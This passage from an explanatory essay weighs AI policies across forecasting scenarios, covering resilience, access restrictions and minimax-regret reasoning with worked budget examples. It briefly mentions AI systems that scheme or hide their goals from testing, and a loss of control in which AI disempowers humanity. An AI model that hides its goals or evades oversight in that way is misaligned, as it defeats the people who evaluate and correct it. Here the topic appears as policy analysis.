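| Watch for rapid improvement in secret | Whether AI that automates AI research would set off an intelligence explosion or run short of something else, such as real-world data |

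The last row shows that people with opposite forecasts can both favor openness about AI. *AI 2027* forecasts an intelligence explosion and says governments should find out if one starts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt one will happen, but they think information about new capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public. If either forecast is wrong, the other side's reason for openness still stands.

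Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. If that counts as science, one of their shared forecasts failed more than two years early, but none of the policies in the table depended on it.

The statement claims too much when it calls its policies sensible "in any possible future world", because it compares only two views. Someone who thinks all further training of powerful AI is reckless might find the policies dangerously weak, and someone who thinks audits mainly protect large companies from competition might oppose some of them.

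The statement also doesn't show that the policies would be enough. Suppose an action yields 2 in each of the three scenarios in the budget table. It helps in all of them, but its regrets are 8, 4 and 7, so its worst regret is twice that of B. Similarly, Kokotajlo could believe that audits and whistleblower protections are worth having but fall far short of what strong AGI in 2030 would require. The five authors did not say how much money or political effort each policy deserves, and their forecasts would probably lead them to disagree again about that.

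### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should not base drastic policies on such figures. They favoured a strategy of *resilience*, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover.

They contrasted this with *nonproliferation*, which would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few developers. They argued that nonproliferation could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It would concentrate power and reduce competition, and a flaw in one of the few permitted models could affect everyone who relied on it. It would also become harder to enforce as the cost of building capable models fell. Defences at the point of attack, such as fixing faulty software, work regardless of which model the attacker used.

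Barak, a computer scientist connected with both Harvard and OpenAI, gives examples from biology: earlier detection of viruses, faster vaccine development and better protective equipment. These would help against both engineered and natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted if AI never helped anybody make a pathogen. Resilience is attractive as a robust strategy because much of its benefit does not depend on any claim about AI.

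Resilience is less convincing as a defence against a loss of control, because it depends on people noticing an attack, responding to it and rebuilding afterwards, which they couldn't do if an AI had permanently disempowered humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage the effects of AI alongside alignment. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This disagreement affects how a government should divide its budget. If it worries mostly about criminals using AI, it can put nearly all the money into defences, but if it expects superhuman AI within ten years, it also needs to spend a large share on alignment.

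### Measures that help in one scenario and harm in another

Some of the most important policies help in one scenario through the same feature that makes them harmful in another. Barak considers five broad ways AI could turn out very badly: people use it to cause a catastrophe, people lose control of it, a few people seize power, authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones, or many smaller problems combine into what he calls a "hot mess". Fear of misuse is a reason for more control, such as limiting the best models to trusted users, but fear of concentrated power is a reason for more distribution, such as wide access and greater openness about how governments and laboratories use AI.

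Barak describes how a sensible response to one danger could lead to another. In this story, job losses turn the public against AI, then terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models. The best systems now serve only national security and the laboratories' own research, and rumours spread about what they can do. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Barak offers this as a rough illustration, not a forecast.

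Suppose restricting access to a new model has a payoff of 6 if misuse is the main danger and −4 if concentrated power is, and open release has the reverse payoffs. Either choice could turn out 10 points worse than the other, so each has a worst regret of 10. A government could compromise by giving the model first to people who defend hospitals and power stations, and then to everyone. If the compromise has payoffs of 3 and 2 in the two scenarios, its worst regret is only 4. But the first users might keep their privileged access permanently. If that risk lowers the second payoff from 2 to −3, the worst regret rises to 9, which is hardly better than that of restricting access or releasing the model openly.

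Barak proposes narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He expects AI to help defenders of computer systems more than attackers in the long run, because it makes fixing faults cheap and gives small organisations security help they could not otherwise afford. He therefore wants at least as much effort to go into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time to build other defences. So a laboratory might release a model's programming abilities widely while restricting what the model will discuss about viruses.

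This approach works best where people can measure a danger before it does much harm, so it works less well for an AI that hides its goals. Barak thinks current models don't scheme in this way, but he accepts that testing for scheming will get harder as models become stronger and more aware of their situation. A government that waits for a clear measurement may then act too late.

He also lists measures that would help in most of his scenarios, including research on AI safety, stronger defences against cyberattacks and bioweapons, laws against using AI to grab power, and better AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments. These overlap a good deal with the joint statement. Finding policies that everyone can accept leaves fewer disputes, but a government that adopted all of these measures would still have to decide who gets access to the most powerful models.

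Some policies may combine control with distribution. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, called for total transparency in research and broad access to AI, because people often assume that an AI pause must concentrate power. But a pause that stopped companies from training new models but let them keep selling existing ones could intensify commercial competition, as each company tried to win customers before training resumed.

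### When the set leaves out the future that matters

Planners can test a plan only against the scenarios they have included. Lempert and colleagues describe 74 commentators who in 1893 predicted American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, and another thought that three hours would be a long day's work. A few predicted well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would.

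Lempert and colleagues argue that any choice of a few scenarios is arbitrary and will miss important futures. The British set has six uncertainties with five possible scores each, which allows 15,625 combinations, and it describes five of them. Many of the others are incoherent or nearly identical to these five, but some are coherent and distinct. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more widely. It acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption low even if AI is very capable, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios centres on that possibility, so an official planning for unemployment would have to construct one that does.

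The choice of scenarios can also be biased. Psychological research suggests that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event to stories about slow change, and extra detail can make a story seem more probable than it is. A gradual loss of human influence over institutions is therefore easy to leave out, or to include in such a weak form that every plan would still work. Politics can also bias the choice. The United Nations' panel on climate change once produced 40 scenarios of future emissions, and Lempert and colleagues note that the panel's need for consensus kept deeply unpleasant futures out of the set.

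Generating thousands of scenarios by computer is a partial solution. It fills in combinations that a small group would overlook, and searching for failures can turn up a future that nobody thought to write about. But the computer can only vary what its model contains. A model that measures AI progress by a single number will never produce a future in which AI is brilliant at research but unreliable at booking flights. Outside critics can help fill such gaps, as the RAND colleagues did with their surprises. For AI, Sotala's list of routes would be a useful source of futures to add.

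### When one remote scenario decides the choice

Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include a future when in doubt, since leaving out an important one is the worse mistake. This is good advice for finding weaknesses in a plan, but it creates a problem if the analyst then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret, because that rule ignores how likely each future is.

Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario to the budget example, in which progress is explosive. A and B are both worth 0 there, and C is worth 12. The worst regret is now 12 for A and B but still 10 for C, so the rule selects C instead of B, and it would do so even if the chance of explosive progress were one in a billion. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, C has a higher expected value than B only when the chance of explosive progress is above about 14%.

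Savage saw several problems of this kind with his own rule. Rare disasters can influence it too much, and a view counts the same whether one person or a thousand hold it. People can also manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs. A lobbyist who wants more money for C only has to show that explosive progress belongs in the table, not that it is likely.

Adding an *action* can also distort the result. If an action D with payoffs of −2, 0 and 16 is added to the original three scenarios, its worst regret is 12, so the rule would not select it. But D's payoff of 16 under fast progress raises B's worst regret to 11, while C's remains 10. The rule now favours C over B because of an option the government would reject. The analyst should therefore leave out actions the government could never carry out, and check whether removing any other action changes the choice.

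A supporter of the rule can reply that a one-in-a-billion figure isn't available for AI. If nobody can agree whether the chance of explosive progress is 1% or 30%, dismissing the scenario as remote assumes what is in dispute. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for reporting the threshold than for following the rule. The government can say that B is better unless the chance of explosive progress exceeds about 14%, and each official can compare that with their own estimate.

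Besides considering the worst case, Lempert and colleagues suggest examining any scenario that turns out to be decisive, and removing it if it proves implausible on reflection. They also want decision-makers to know which of the remaining futures they are treating as unimportant. A government that chose B in this example would record that it is betting against explosive progress and decide in advance what evidence would make it shift the money to C.
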